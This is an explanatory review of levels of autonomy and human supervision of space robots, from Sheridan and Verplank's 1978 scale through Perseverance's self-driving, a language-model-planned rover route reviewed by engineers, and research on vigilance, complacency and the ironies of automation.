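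The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as whether to cross a particular slope now. A rover might be at level 10 for setting the speed of each wheel and at level 1 for choosing a crater. Johnson and colleagues object that researchers later applied the levels to whole systems and teams, where one number has to cover thousands of decisions. Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

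### Four functions instead of one

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem by giving a machine a separate level of automation for each of four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The 1978 scale had dealt mainly with the last two. But a computer can also help a person notice and understand things, for example by pointing a camera or predicting where a vehicle will be in a minute. A designer can automate this help heavily while leaving every decision to the person.

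A Mars rover such as Opportunity, on a drive where it finds its own way around rocks, would have roughly the following profile.

| Function | The rover's part | The team's part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Photographs the ground just ahead | Chooses what else to photograph | High for hazards, low for science |
| Analysing it | Works out which nearby ground is too rough or steep | Studies the wider terrain on Earth | High nearby, low farther off |
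| Deciding | Picks a path around obstacles | Picks the destination and the limits of the drive | About 7 for the path, 1 for the destination |
| Acting | Drives and stops at hazards | Reads the results afterwards | About 7 |

The profile shows that the team chooses the rover's destination but not its path, which an average of these entries would hide. However, three of the four rows need two levels, one for what the rover handles on the spot and one for what the team handles from Earth.

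Separating the functions also helps with an old argument about whether pilots or an automatic system should land the Space Shuttle. Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008), in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions*, describe this argument as a search for the right level of automation. The Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but NASA never tested it in flight because it had only a few Shuttles and judged the risk too high. Pilots also felt that the system would leave them less aware of the vehicle and less able to control it. Manual landing required expensive training. A pilot typically made 600 practice landings in a training aircraft before a first spaceflight, and a commander usually made several thousand. Those flights also prepared crews for emergencies in which the automation might fail.

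Even a pilot who landed the Shuttle "manually" was not at level 1, because a computer filtered the pilot's stick movements before moving the control surfaces. The pilot made the decisions, but shared the work of carrying them out with the computer. Engineers strengthened the filtering after a 1977 test flight in which the pilot's corrections and the Shuttle's responses reinforced each other and the vehicle began to oscillate.

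Sim and colleagues found the same disagreement over a planned lunar lander. Some engineers wanted pilots to steer the last phase, as they had on Apollo, because people might recognise safe ground better than sensors and maps could. Others trusted modern sensors to land the craft while the crew supervised. Both sides argued mostly qualitatively, and Sim and colleagues considered the matter unresolved. Organisations can also settle such questions by custom. At the time, the US Army let its Shadow drones land automatically. The Air Force required human pilots to land its Predators, although they flew similar missions and could also land themselves.

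### Scales made for space

Space agencies have made their own scales, partly because the distance between person and machine matters so much to them. In the 1980s the NASA study *The Human Role in Space* sorted work into six categories by how directly a person takes part. In *manual* work an astronaut uses simple hand tools, and in *supported* work the astronaut also uses equipment such as foot restraints. *Augmented* work strengthens the person's senses or muscles, for instance with a power tool. *Teleoperated* and *supervised* work correspond to teleoperation and supervisory control, and in *independent* work the machine needs as little human help as possible. The first four categories leave the person in direct control, so they would all fall near the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

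The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes engineering standards for European space projects, grades a spacecraft's autonomy by what controllers on Earth have to send it. At level E1, controllers run the mission largely in real time, and the spacecraft has a limited ability to protect itself. At E2, it carries out a stored schedule of commands. At E3, it can adapt its operations to events on board, and at E4, it receives goals and replans its work to meet them.

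The E levels are practical for planning a mission because they determine what software the spacecraft needs and how often controllers must communicate with it. But unlike the 1978 scale, they don't specify whether the spacecraft needs human approval before it acts. A spacecraft at E4 might send each new plan to Earth for approval, which would put it at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, or it might carry out the plan and report later, which would put it at level 7.

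NASA engineers took a third approach in the early 2000s, while developing a flight management program for future crewed spacecraft. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) considered how autonomous such a program should be. They set a level for each function within a system, whereas most of the literature they reviewed treated complete autonomy as the goal for every system. Their scale had eight levels, each with separate descriptions for observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. For each function, the team asked how far people would trust the computer to perform it and how much automation would be worth its cost.

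With this method, a spacecraft's fuel checks could be highly automated while the decision to abandon a docking was much less so. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* (2009) continued the approach after the original project, addressing the same problem for NASA's planned Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to be able to rendezvous and dock with another spacecraft automatically. According to the paper, studies of spacecraft development often identify the division of decision-making authority between people and computers as a main influence on cost, safety and success.

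| Scale | What it grades | Can it show that a person has a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, ten levels | One decision | Yes, at level 6 |
| NASA's human-role study, six categories | How directly a person takes part in the work | No |
| European standard, E1 to E4 | What the ground sends and what the spacecraft works out | No |
| NASA's function-by-function scale, eight levels | Each function separately, in four parts | Yes, for each function |

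### Changing the level during the work

All of these scales can describe a machine with a fixed level of autonomy, but a level that suits a rover on flat ground may be wrong at the edge of a crater. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, uses *adjustable autonomy* to mean a system's ability to move among many levels while it operates. The researchers wanted to minimize the need for human intervention while still letting people intervene as much as they liked.

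An astronaut on Mars might let a rover drive itself across dull terrain and take over at an interesting outcrop. The astronaut could also leave the driving to the rover and control only the camera. Life-support equipment needs the same flexibility. The crew must be able to switch off all or part of the automatic control to change a battery or calibrate a sensor, and the system must keep everyone alive in the meantime.

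Dorais and colleagues allow "level" of autonomy to mean several things that can change independently. A rover's level rises when it can follow a more complex command, such as finding evidence of layers in a rock instead of driving straight for 10 metres. It also rises when the rover runs its instruments as well as its wheels, works alone for a year instead of a day, or may override a person's command, for instance one that would tip it over. Only the last change necessarily reduces the supervisor's authority, though a supervisor might welcome the protection.

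A person, another system or the machine itself can adjust the level of autonomy. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, gives the usual terms as *adaptable* autonomy when a person assigns the level and *adaptive* autonomy when the system changes it, typically by taking on more when the person is overloaded. With adaptable autonomy, a supervisor who requires approval for every slope keeps that power until they give it up. But if the autonomy is adaptive, the software might move from level 5 to level 7 when the supervisor is busiest, leaving them no veto over the next slope.

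In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues let people choose how much autonomy the software has at each step of the written procedures that astronauts and ground controllers follow. In *manual* mode, a person does the step and tells the software when it is done. In *automated* mode, the software does the step. In *consent* mode, the software asks for permission first, and if the person refuses, it stops the procedure and exits. A step without its own setting uses the setting for the whole procedure.

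Procedure writers can restrict these choices. They can reserve a step for a person because a flight rule requires it or because no sensor can confirm that the step worked. Schreckenghost and colleagues tested the system on a simulated fault in the space station's power supply, in which a switch trips and everything downstream loses power. They ran the repair procedure once with every step done by hand and once with some steps automated, without rewriting it. They also used the system to supervise a robot called Centaur with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds.

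When engineers prepared the procedures for automation, they found that the written steps often left out the conditions that had to hold before the next step was safe, because crews learned these in training. The engineers had to write the conditions down before a computer could check them.

Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* describes a system they built to let one person manage several robots on the ground. The operator alone chose each robot's mode: dormant, driven by joystick, guided by waypoints, biased towards a goal, or fully autonomous. The paper compares the need for autonomy when an operator's attention is divided with the need under signal delay. While the operator attends to one robot, the others wait for attention much as a distant robot waits for a signal. A robot driven by joystick can be very effective while someone attends to it, but it fails soon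 after they look away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective at its best, but neglect hardly affects its performance.

Even in joystick mode, the operator shared control of the steering. The robot had a ring of sonars that measured the distance to nearby objects. In each cycle, its software combined eight "votes" on where to go, one from the joystick and seven from the sonars that faced closest to the operator's chosen direction. A sonar with more than 65 inches of clear space voted for its own direction. One that detected an object within 40 inches voted against it, with a strength of

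*V* = *R* × (*d* − 40) / 40

where *d* is the distance in inches and *R* is the sonar's weight, which was highest, at 0.8, for the sonar that faced the way the operator was steering. An object 10 inches away in that direction therefore produced a vote of −0.6. The joystick's vote had a weight of 1.4, so a determined operator could outvote any one sonar. Because a vote could still end in a collision, a separate program predicted where the robot was heading and vetoed any direction that would take it out of the space the sonars showed to be clear.

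In this system the person has full authority over the level of autonomy, but the machine can veto the person's steering. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list does not include this arrangement, because any veto in it belongs to the person.

Failures are the strongest practical reason to let people return a robot to lower levels of autonomy. Sim and colleagues counted seven failures on Spirit and Opportunity that would have ended or severely limited their missions if people on Earth had been unable to intervene. In one, Spirit's software restarted hundreds of times a day until controllers told the rover to start up without its flash memory, where the fault lay. Sim and colleagues concluded that lower levels of automation might suit such missions better. The count is also consistent with a rover that normally works at a high level of autonomy but gives people direct access to its software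 when something breaks.

### Whether levels are worth keeping

Johnson and colleagues, the most thorough critics of levels, argue that "autonomy" mixes two properties. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to do a job without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. By their analysis, a machine that can find the options, choose one and carry it out, but takes each step only when a person asks, is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. Calling it "semi-autonomous" because it falls halfway up the scale would describe neither property.

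A higher number also does not always mean that the person has less power. At level 3 the computer narrows the options and the person chooses. But if the rover's supervisor has no other way to learn about the terrain, and every route on the computer's list crosses the slope, the computer has already decided that the rover will cross it. A supervisor at level 6 with good pictures and a generous time limit might be better placed to keep the rover off the slope.

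Critics also dispute the assumption that every gain in autonomy reduces human control. A rover that can measure its own tilt and stop at a set angle is more autonomous than one that cannot, but it also gives its supervisor more control, because the supervisor can set a tilt limit that applies even when the two are out of contact. The trade-off still exists for a single decision, however. If the supervisor chooses a route around a slope and the computer selects one across it, only one of them can have final authority over the route.

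In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board argued that levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it worked with its operator. It wanted designers to state which thinking tasks belonged to the person and which to the machine, and to let the division vary between phases of a mission.

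Critics also complain that the levels do not help designers choose among them. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the 1978 scale was never meant to guide design. This is a fair defence of Sheridan and Verplank, but it does not help the engineers who have since tried to design with it. Jamieson and Skraaning add that models of levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, keeps levels but treats them as one design choice among several, alongside which functions to automate and when. She expects the level for a task to shift as needs change.

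The two sides are closer than the board's advice suggests. A list of who does which tasks in each phase of a mission is much like Proud and colleagues' function-by-function scale without the numbers. The numbers are of little use for ranking machines, but they are still a quick way to specify whether a person must approve an action, may veto it or will only be told about it.

Designers consider many factors that no scale of autonomy includes. Smith and colleagues interviewed five professionals from different space companies in November 2023. Long delays and weak data links led the interviewees to design for more autonomy, while slow onboard computers and untested equipment led them to favour human control. Money also mattered, and one interviewee compared developing autonomy to "spending $100 to save a nickel". Another did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning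 all of the propellant". Yet one company let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could have made the situation more dangerous. Five interviews cannot show how common such decisions are, but they show that a company may give people the power to abort for reasons other than safety.

### Software agents and the role of the user

The same questions now arise with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software or booking travel over many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help, and a *collaborator* shares the planning and work with it. A *consultant* gives advice while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is blocked or about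 to do something risky, and an *observer* watches it work.

Like Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, Feng and colleagues grade a machine by what it leaves to a person. They also separate autonomy from ability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval often. But approval is more limited in their scheme. At level 5 of the older scale, the computer needs a person to approve the specific action, whereas the agent's approver sees only actions that someone has marked in advance as needing consent. The observer has no regular part in the decisions but has an emergency off switch, a function that Sheridan and Verplank left off their list.

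## Supervision of space robots in flight

When NASA began planning a permanent space station in the early 1980s, it had to decide which jobs to give to astronauts and which to machines. Its crewed and robotic programmes had long worked in separate parts of the agency and competed for the same money, so each had an interest in the decision. According to *NASA Space Station Automation* (Firschein, Georgeff and colleagues, 1985), Congress asked NASA to set up a committee that would identify, by April 1985, promising automation and robotics for the station.

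Supporters of sending astronauts could point to Apollo 11, whose planned landing spot turned out to be in a boulder field. The pilot flew on to a safer spot. The two Viking landers that reached Mars in 1976 had nobody aboard to change course, so planners chose the flattest sites they could find. Astronauts also rescued Skylab, the first American space station, by freeing a jammed solar panel and putting up a sunshade.

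One argument for using machines was that astronauts had little time for experiments. Skylab crews could spend only about a quarter of their time on them and needed the rest for sleep, meals, exercise and upkeep. Mission planners had also written rules for most of the emergencies they could foresee, and a computer might follow a rule as well as an astronaut. But airlines had already had serious accidents in which the crew did not fully understand the automatic controls and had too little practice flying without them. One proposal to get past the dispute was to measure work in "human-equivalents". One unit was the work one person could do in space, whether it was done by an astronaut, an astronaut working part-time with a robot, a robot run from the ground or a fully autonomous machine.

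Using such a unit required knowing how well each arrangement worked. NASA's station robot, the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, never flew, and Germany and Japan ran the early tests of ground-controlled arms in orbit.

### Arms in orbit with several seconds of delay

In 1993 people on the ground controlled ROTEX, the German arm aboard the Shuttle, despite a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds. Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, describe two methods tested in the experiment. In one, the operator steered the arm with a predictive display, while software on board helped carry out the movements. The other was a form of supervisory control called tele-sensor programming. The operator sent instructions instead of movements and monitored the result, while the arm used its sensors to work out the details.

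Japan's Engineering Test Satellite VII (ETS-VII) left more of the work to the person. In 1999 operators on the ground used its arm to do sliding tasks and put a peg in a hole, with a delay of seven seconds. They guided the peg themselves and felt the contact forces through their controls. Sheridan had warned that delayed forces on the operator's hand make the whole system unstable, but the ETS-VII team modified the controller and completed both kinds of task. His warning therefore applies to a plain force link, and better control software can overcome the instability.

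Neither flight showed whether a person or a machine does the same job better under delay. Hambuchen and colleagues ran a small comparison on the ground, in which Robonaut, a NASA humanoid robot, had to grasp a fixed handrail of the kind astronauts use on spacewalks.

| Who controlled the grasp | Time to finish | Time in contact | Greatest force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, no delay | 25 s | 10 s | 117 N |
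| A person, two-second delay | 48 s | 23 s | 137 N |
| The robot | 35 s | 25 s | 28 N |

The robot was slower than a person working without a delay but faster than a person working with one. Its peak force was also much lower, equal to the weight of about 3 kilograms instead of 14, which matters for a machine that nobody can repair. However, the result covers only one simple movement, and the robot's vision system already had a model of the handrail.

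The same team also tried to free the supervisor from giving orders. The supervisor reached for a handrail in a virtual scene, and software estimated from the first part of the movement which rail they wanted. If the estimate was good enough, the robot started its own grasp before the supervisor had finished reaching. This saves time, but a hesitant reach towards the wrong rail could set off a grasp that the supervisor never meant to order. A separate safety manager in the control room watched both the supervisor and the robot.

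### Astronauts above, robots below

Astronauts in orbit around Mars could supervise robots on the surface with almost no delay. Space agencies have rehearsed this by having crews on the space station command robots on Earth.

In a Canadian experiment in 2009, an astronaut searched files from a rover for unusually warm or cold spots and sent back a list of commands for driving to them. The astronaut could not intervene after sending the list. The rover kept itself safe and completed six such lists in three hours. A later NASA experiment allowed closer supervision. Three astronauts, each in a session of three and a half hours, had a rover called K10 survey a site, set up a mock radio telescope and inspect it, over a link with a delay of at most 0.75 seconds. They valued the rover's ability to detect hazards, which reduced the mental effort of watching it.

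Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues report a more ambitious test in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*. Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot with two arms and a wheeled base, stood in a laboratory in Germany among three solar-powered units that represented a solar farm on Mars. Paolo Nespoli, Jack Fischer and Randy Bresnik commanded it from the space station in August 2017, and Scott Tingle did so in March 2018.

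The astronauts used a tablet that showed live video from the robot's cameras. When they touched a solar panel in the picture, the tablet listed the actions the robot could perform on it at that moment, and they chose one. Tingle also had to set some details, such as the angle at which the robot should leave a panel. The robot planned the steps and arm movements. If its first plan proved physically impossible, its software searched for another.

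The astronauts monitored the robot using the video instead of pages of sensor readings. The software drew an outline on the video wherever the robot's internal model placed an object. If the outline did not line up with the real panel, the astronaut could see that the robot had the position wrong and might need recalibrating.

The astronauts completed every task, including some they had not trained for, without written step-by-step procedures. The evidence consists of these successes and the comments of four people, and includes no comparison with another way of controlling the robot.

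The astronauts also had less choice than it appeared from the tablet, because mission control filtered the list of commands and could change it during the work to guide them towards the goal. Schmaus and colleagues say this keeps the astronaut in charge. But an astronaut who picks from a list that others have shortened is in the same position as a supervisor at level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

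All four astronauts asked for commands at both higher and lower levels of autonomy. They wanted to hand over whole jobs when things went well, and to move the robot's hand directly when it met something it could not handle. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), by researchers from the German and European space agencies, describes what came next. In 2019 Luca Parmitano, on the station, drove a rover on Earth and collected rocks with its arm, feeling the contact forces in his own hand. Delays of up to a second could have made this unstable, so the software kept account of the energy he put in,

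*E* = ∫ *F* *v* d*t*

where *F* is the force and *v* the speed of the movement. The rover slowed its arm whenever it was about to pass on more energy than that. Parmitano collected all his samples, and then asked whether the robot could do more on its own.

In 2022 the researchers let the supervisor choose between automatic and manual control of a rover. Thomas Reiter, a former astronaut, operated it on a lava field on Mount Etna from a nearby town. He often used automatic rock-picking but was less keen on automatic driving, which seemed to take more effort than using a joystick. The team concluded that more automation does not always mean less work, and suspected that trust, delay and the quality of feedback all affect which kind of control people prefer.

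Surface Avatar, the follow-on project, extends this choice to a team of four robots under one astronaut. Samantha Cristoforetti and Jessica Watkins carried out two preliminary tests from the station in 2022, before a first large experiment planned for 2023. Two difficulties are predicting which level of autonomy will suit each task and giving the four robots a shared picture of their surroundings.

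### A day's drive on Mars

The longest trial of supervisory control has been on Mars rovers. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, receives its commands in advance, as earlier rovers did. Its drivers study pictures taken from orbit and by the rover, then mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also outline areas the rover must avoid and set limits, such as how much its wheels may slip before it must stop. A simulation then checks where the commands should take the rover and whether it will meet hazards. The drivers send the plan through NASA's network of large antennas and see the results after the drive. A team of up to 60 engineers runs the rover's wheels, arm and sampling equipment, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

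The rover builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of pictures and compares possible paths. It also measures how far it has actually moved by tracking features from one picture to the next, a method called *visual odometry*. If the wheels have turned enough to cover 10 metres but the pictures show that the rover moved only 5, it has lost half the distance to slipping. A separate computer processes the pictures in milliseconds, so the rover can map the ground while driving.

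The drivers choose how much of this information the rover may act on. Maimone and colleagues divide the rover's first 42.3 kilometres, up to December 2025, by driving mode.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards it detects and areas the drivers have forbidden | 31.9 km | 75.3% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9.9 km | 23.4% |
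| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops before a hazard | 0.26 km | 0.6% |
| Avoid keep-out zones | Steers around forbidden areas only | 0 km | 0% |

The mission usually gives a higher figure, of more than 90 percent autonomous driving. According to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, this includes about 15 percent of the distance up to September 2024 for which the rover mapped the ground but still followed the path from Earth. Some of this mapping may have been preparation for the rover to find its own way. In September 2021, according to JPL engineer Vandi Verma, it used the first 8 metres of a drive to build a map and then chose its own path for 167 metres. The 75 percent figure is a better measure of how much of the driving followed a path the rover chose.

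Even 75 percent is far above the share for earlier rovers, which was about 6.2 percent for Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), and about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). But these shares also reflect more than software. In JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, an engineer explains that sharp little rocks were making holes in Curiosity's wheels and that its navigation software did not avoid them. Priorities matter as well. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 campaign in which planners reduced science to a minimum so that the rover could drive itself to an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometres away.

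On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for one Martian day, and chose its own path for 403 of them. To keep the Sun out of the cameras, human planners had scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm and had allowed for the tilt of the ground. NASA (2026) announced in October that the rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. It had covered 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, slightly more than Opportunity covered in almost 15.

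### When the rover stops itself

Most of Perseverance's self-driven trips end when the allotted time runs out. The rover also stops if it can find no safe path. Verma and colleagues regard most of these stops as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. In spring 2024 it reached ground so difficult that it could find no way through with its cautious settings. The drivers planned the path themselves for two months, until the rover reached an old river valley.

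People sometimes have to loosen the rover's protections. In late 2024, it crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing. This stretch caused 34 failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025, and ended two drives early. For the third drive, the team switched off the standard response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels that far without moving forward, and the ground had been firm. The rover got across. The software could detect the visual odometry failures, but people had to consider the wheels and the soil to decide whether the rover could safely go 20 metres without a successful measurement.

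An automatic stop can also do damage. When a buried rock jammed one of the steering motors, the motor's brake could not close until another motor on the same circuit had stopped. Meanwhile, the jammed motor sprang backwards, and the brake closed on it while it was still turning. Each motor could survive five of these events, and by early 2024 one had gone through three in 156 Martian days. The team halted all driving until it had found the cause, and changed nine settings to make the motors slow down gradually. Those changes later caused false alarms, which the team fixed with another adjustment.

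Errors in the rover's estimate of its position have also limited how far it can drive alone. These errors grow with distance, and Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* gives its longest autonomous drive as 699.9 metres over three days. In February 2026 the rover began to correct its position by itself, comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit that the team had sent up beforehand. The computer that does this has faulty memory, with at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two results agree to within a tolerance the team set, about 10 centimetres. On the first full attempt, one run failed and the next two matched.

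### A route from a language model

Drivers still draw the trail of waypoints, but on 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance followed trails drawn by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. The rover covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

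Engineers gave the model orbital pictures, slope data and material from years of driving the rover. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. JPL ran those commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

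According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers reviewed the AI's plans and made minor changes, although JPL's announcement says the AI made the route "without the input of human route planners". At one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely. The model had not seen those pictures, but JPL says it used the same imagery and data as human planners.

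The corridor shows why human review was useful in addition to simulation. A simulation can test a route only against the terrain it contains, and the drivers had another view of the real ground. Sand at the edge of a corridor was a serious concern because Spirit had driven into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

The model worked at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It suggested a route, which people could change or reject before the rover moved. The rover's own navigation system could still steer around obstacles between the waypoints. Engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to show how often a reviewer would need to correct a route.

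### Which decisions moved

From ROTEX to Perseverance, machines took over many decisions that depend on fresh measurements, while people kept most of those that depend on the mission's purpose or how much risk to accept.

| Decision | Earlier missions | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How to adjust a grip | Person on ETS-VII; sensors helped on ROTEX | Robot, in Rollin' Justin's tasks |
| How to get around a rock | Mostly people, on Spirit and Opportunity | Rover, for three quarters of Perseverance's distance |
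| Where the rover is | Rover estimated, people corrected | Rover can correct itself against a map |
| Which route to follow | People | People; a language model drafted two routes for their approval |
| How much slip to allow | People | People |
| What to do when the rover is stuck | People | People |
| Where to go, and why | People | People |

The table also helps to explain why people still supervise the rover closely even though it does much of its driving autonomously. In autumn 2024, Perseverance had trouble climbing a slope that its planners had thought looked easy. It stopped repeatedly as its wheels slipped in the loose soil. The drivers noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, guessed that the ground there would be firmer, and reached it by driving the rover across the slope and sometimes backwards. At another site, wheel slip exceeded 94 percent, and the scientists gave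 up the target. The rover could measure its slip in both places, but it could not judge whether the rocks at the top were worth the climb.

People in the industry also have other reasons for leaving some decisions to humans. One of the five professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed had included more human involvement than a mission needed, so that astronauts on a long flight "felt involved". Another said that people in aerospace are used to human involvement and want to "feel like they can take that control back", although this "doesn't really offer anything" for safety. Most of the five were engineers or managers, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so the interviews mainly reflect designers' views of an operator's sense of control. Several of the five trusted the automatic system more than a person under pressure.

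That distrust makes the most sense for actions that take seconds or minutes. One interviewee described a mission with operations that last only a few minutes and a signal delay of an hour or more, so a person who took back control would be acting on outdated information. On Mars, the most useful interventions came between drives, when the team had a day or more to study what had happened and could change the limits, the route or the software.

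## How well people monitor machines that mostly work

*Monitoring* means watching a machine's behaviour and state to notice when it departs from what is wanted. A Mars team can take a day to study its rover's last drive, but someone supervising a robot on the Moon or a city street has to notice trouble as it happens. A useful robot does what is wanted nearly all the time, so the supervisor spends hours looking for problems that almost never occur.

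### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists treat this kind of monitoring as a detection task. At any moment the robot either has a fault or does not, and the supervisor either raises an alarm or does not.

| | Supervisor raises an alarm | Supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The arm has dropped the rock | Hit | Miss |
| The arm still holds the rock | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The Surveyor team had a miss when the stone vanished from the scoop. A supervisor could avoid most misses by stopping the arm at every odd reading, but this would produce many false alarms. Each would interrupt the job for at least a signal's round trip. To reduce both kinds of error, the supervisor needs better information or closer attention.

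When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the supervisor is good at the job. Let *p* be the share of reports that contain a fault, *H* the share of faults the supervisor catches, and *F* the share of normal reports that the supervisor mistakes for faults. The share of alarms that are real is then

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose one report in 1,000 contains a fault, and the supervisor catches 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal reports. Over 100,000 reports, the supervisor catches 95 faults, misses 5 and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of the alarms are real. If engineers improve the robot until one report in 10,000 contains a fault, less than 1 percent of the alarms are real. A supervisor who has stopped the robot for nothing ten times in a row has some reason to hesitate the next time. The same arithmetic applies to automatic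 alarms.

### How attention slips

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour than during it. Later researchers found the same *vigilance decline* in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the search for computer intrusions.

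In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This overstates the result of the dial experiment, in which people went on catching most of the jumps. But that may not be enough if a single missed fault can wreck the machine.

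A supervisor with other work to do may also stop checking a machine that has behaved steadily, which researchers call *complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, each person tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch.

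For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. Some of them had a routine that was constantly poor, so a machine's predictability may be enough to cause complacency even when it performs badly.

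People whose only task was to watch for malfunctions detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. This suggests that complacency depends heavily on whether people have other work to do at the same time. The finding seems to conflict with Mackworth's result, since the people watching the dial also had no other task. The sessions in the flight simulation may have been too short for vigilance to decline.

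A supervisor can also look at the right screen and not know what is going on. For instance, they might know that a valve is important but not whether it is open. *Situation awareness* means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. Experimenters can measure it by freezing a simulation and asking the supervisor questions.

David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley studied situation awareness in 2000 with a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials. They varied how much of the job the computer did. As its share grew, routine performance tended to improve and people found the work less demanding, but their situation awareness tended to fall, as did their performance when the automation broke down and they had to take over by hand.

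### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper explains why a person in that position might struggle. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The "ironies" in its title are results directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that they cannot work out how to automate. People end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest ones.

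The person also gets less practice, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a computer may have become a beginner again. Yet people usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

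Operators who monitor an automated process also know less about its current state than those who control it by hand. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information.

Even when nothing has failed, the person may be unable to check the computer's work. Bainbridge called this checking an impossible task when engineers chose the computer because it makes decisions faster than people and takes more factors into account. Nobody can verify those decisions as they happen, so the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

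Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a joint in a robot arm is slowly seizing. The motor pushes harder, the arm still moves to the right place, and the supervisor sees nothing unusual until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes in the quantities they control.

The argument applies only partly to Perseverance, because its drivers stay in practice by still planning some of its paths, as they did for two months in 2024. They also usually have a day to catch up on the rover's condition. They would find it harder to take over if the rover had found every path itself for years.

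Bainbridge offers reasons and examples more than measurements. A designer could accept the whole argument and still prefer automation, because having fewer emergencies may matter more than handling each one less well. If automation prevents 90 percent of emergencies but makes people twice as likely to mishandle each one that remains, the number of mishandled emergencies still falls by 80 percent. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

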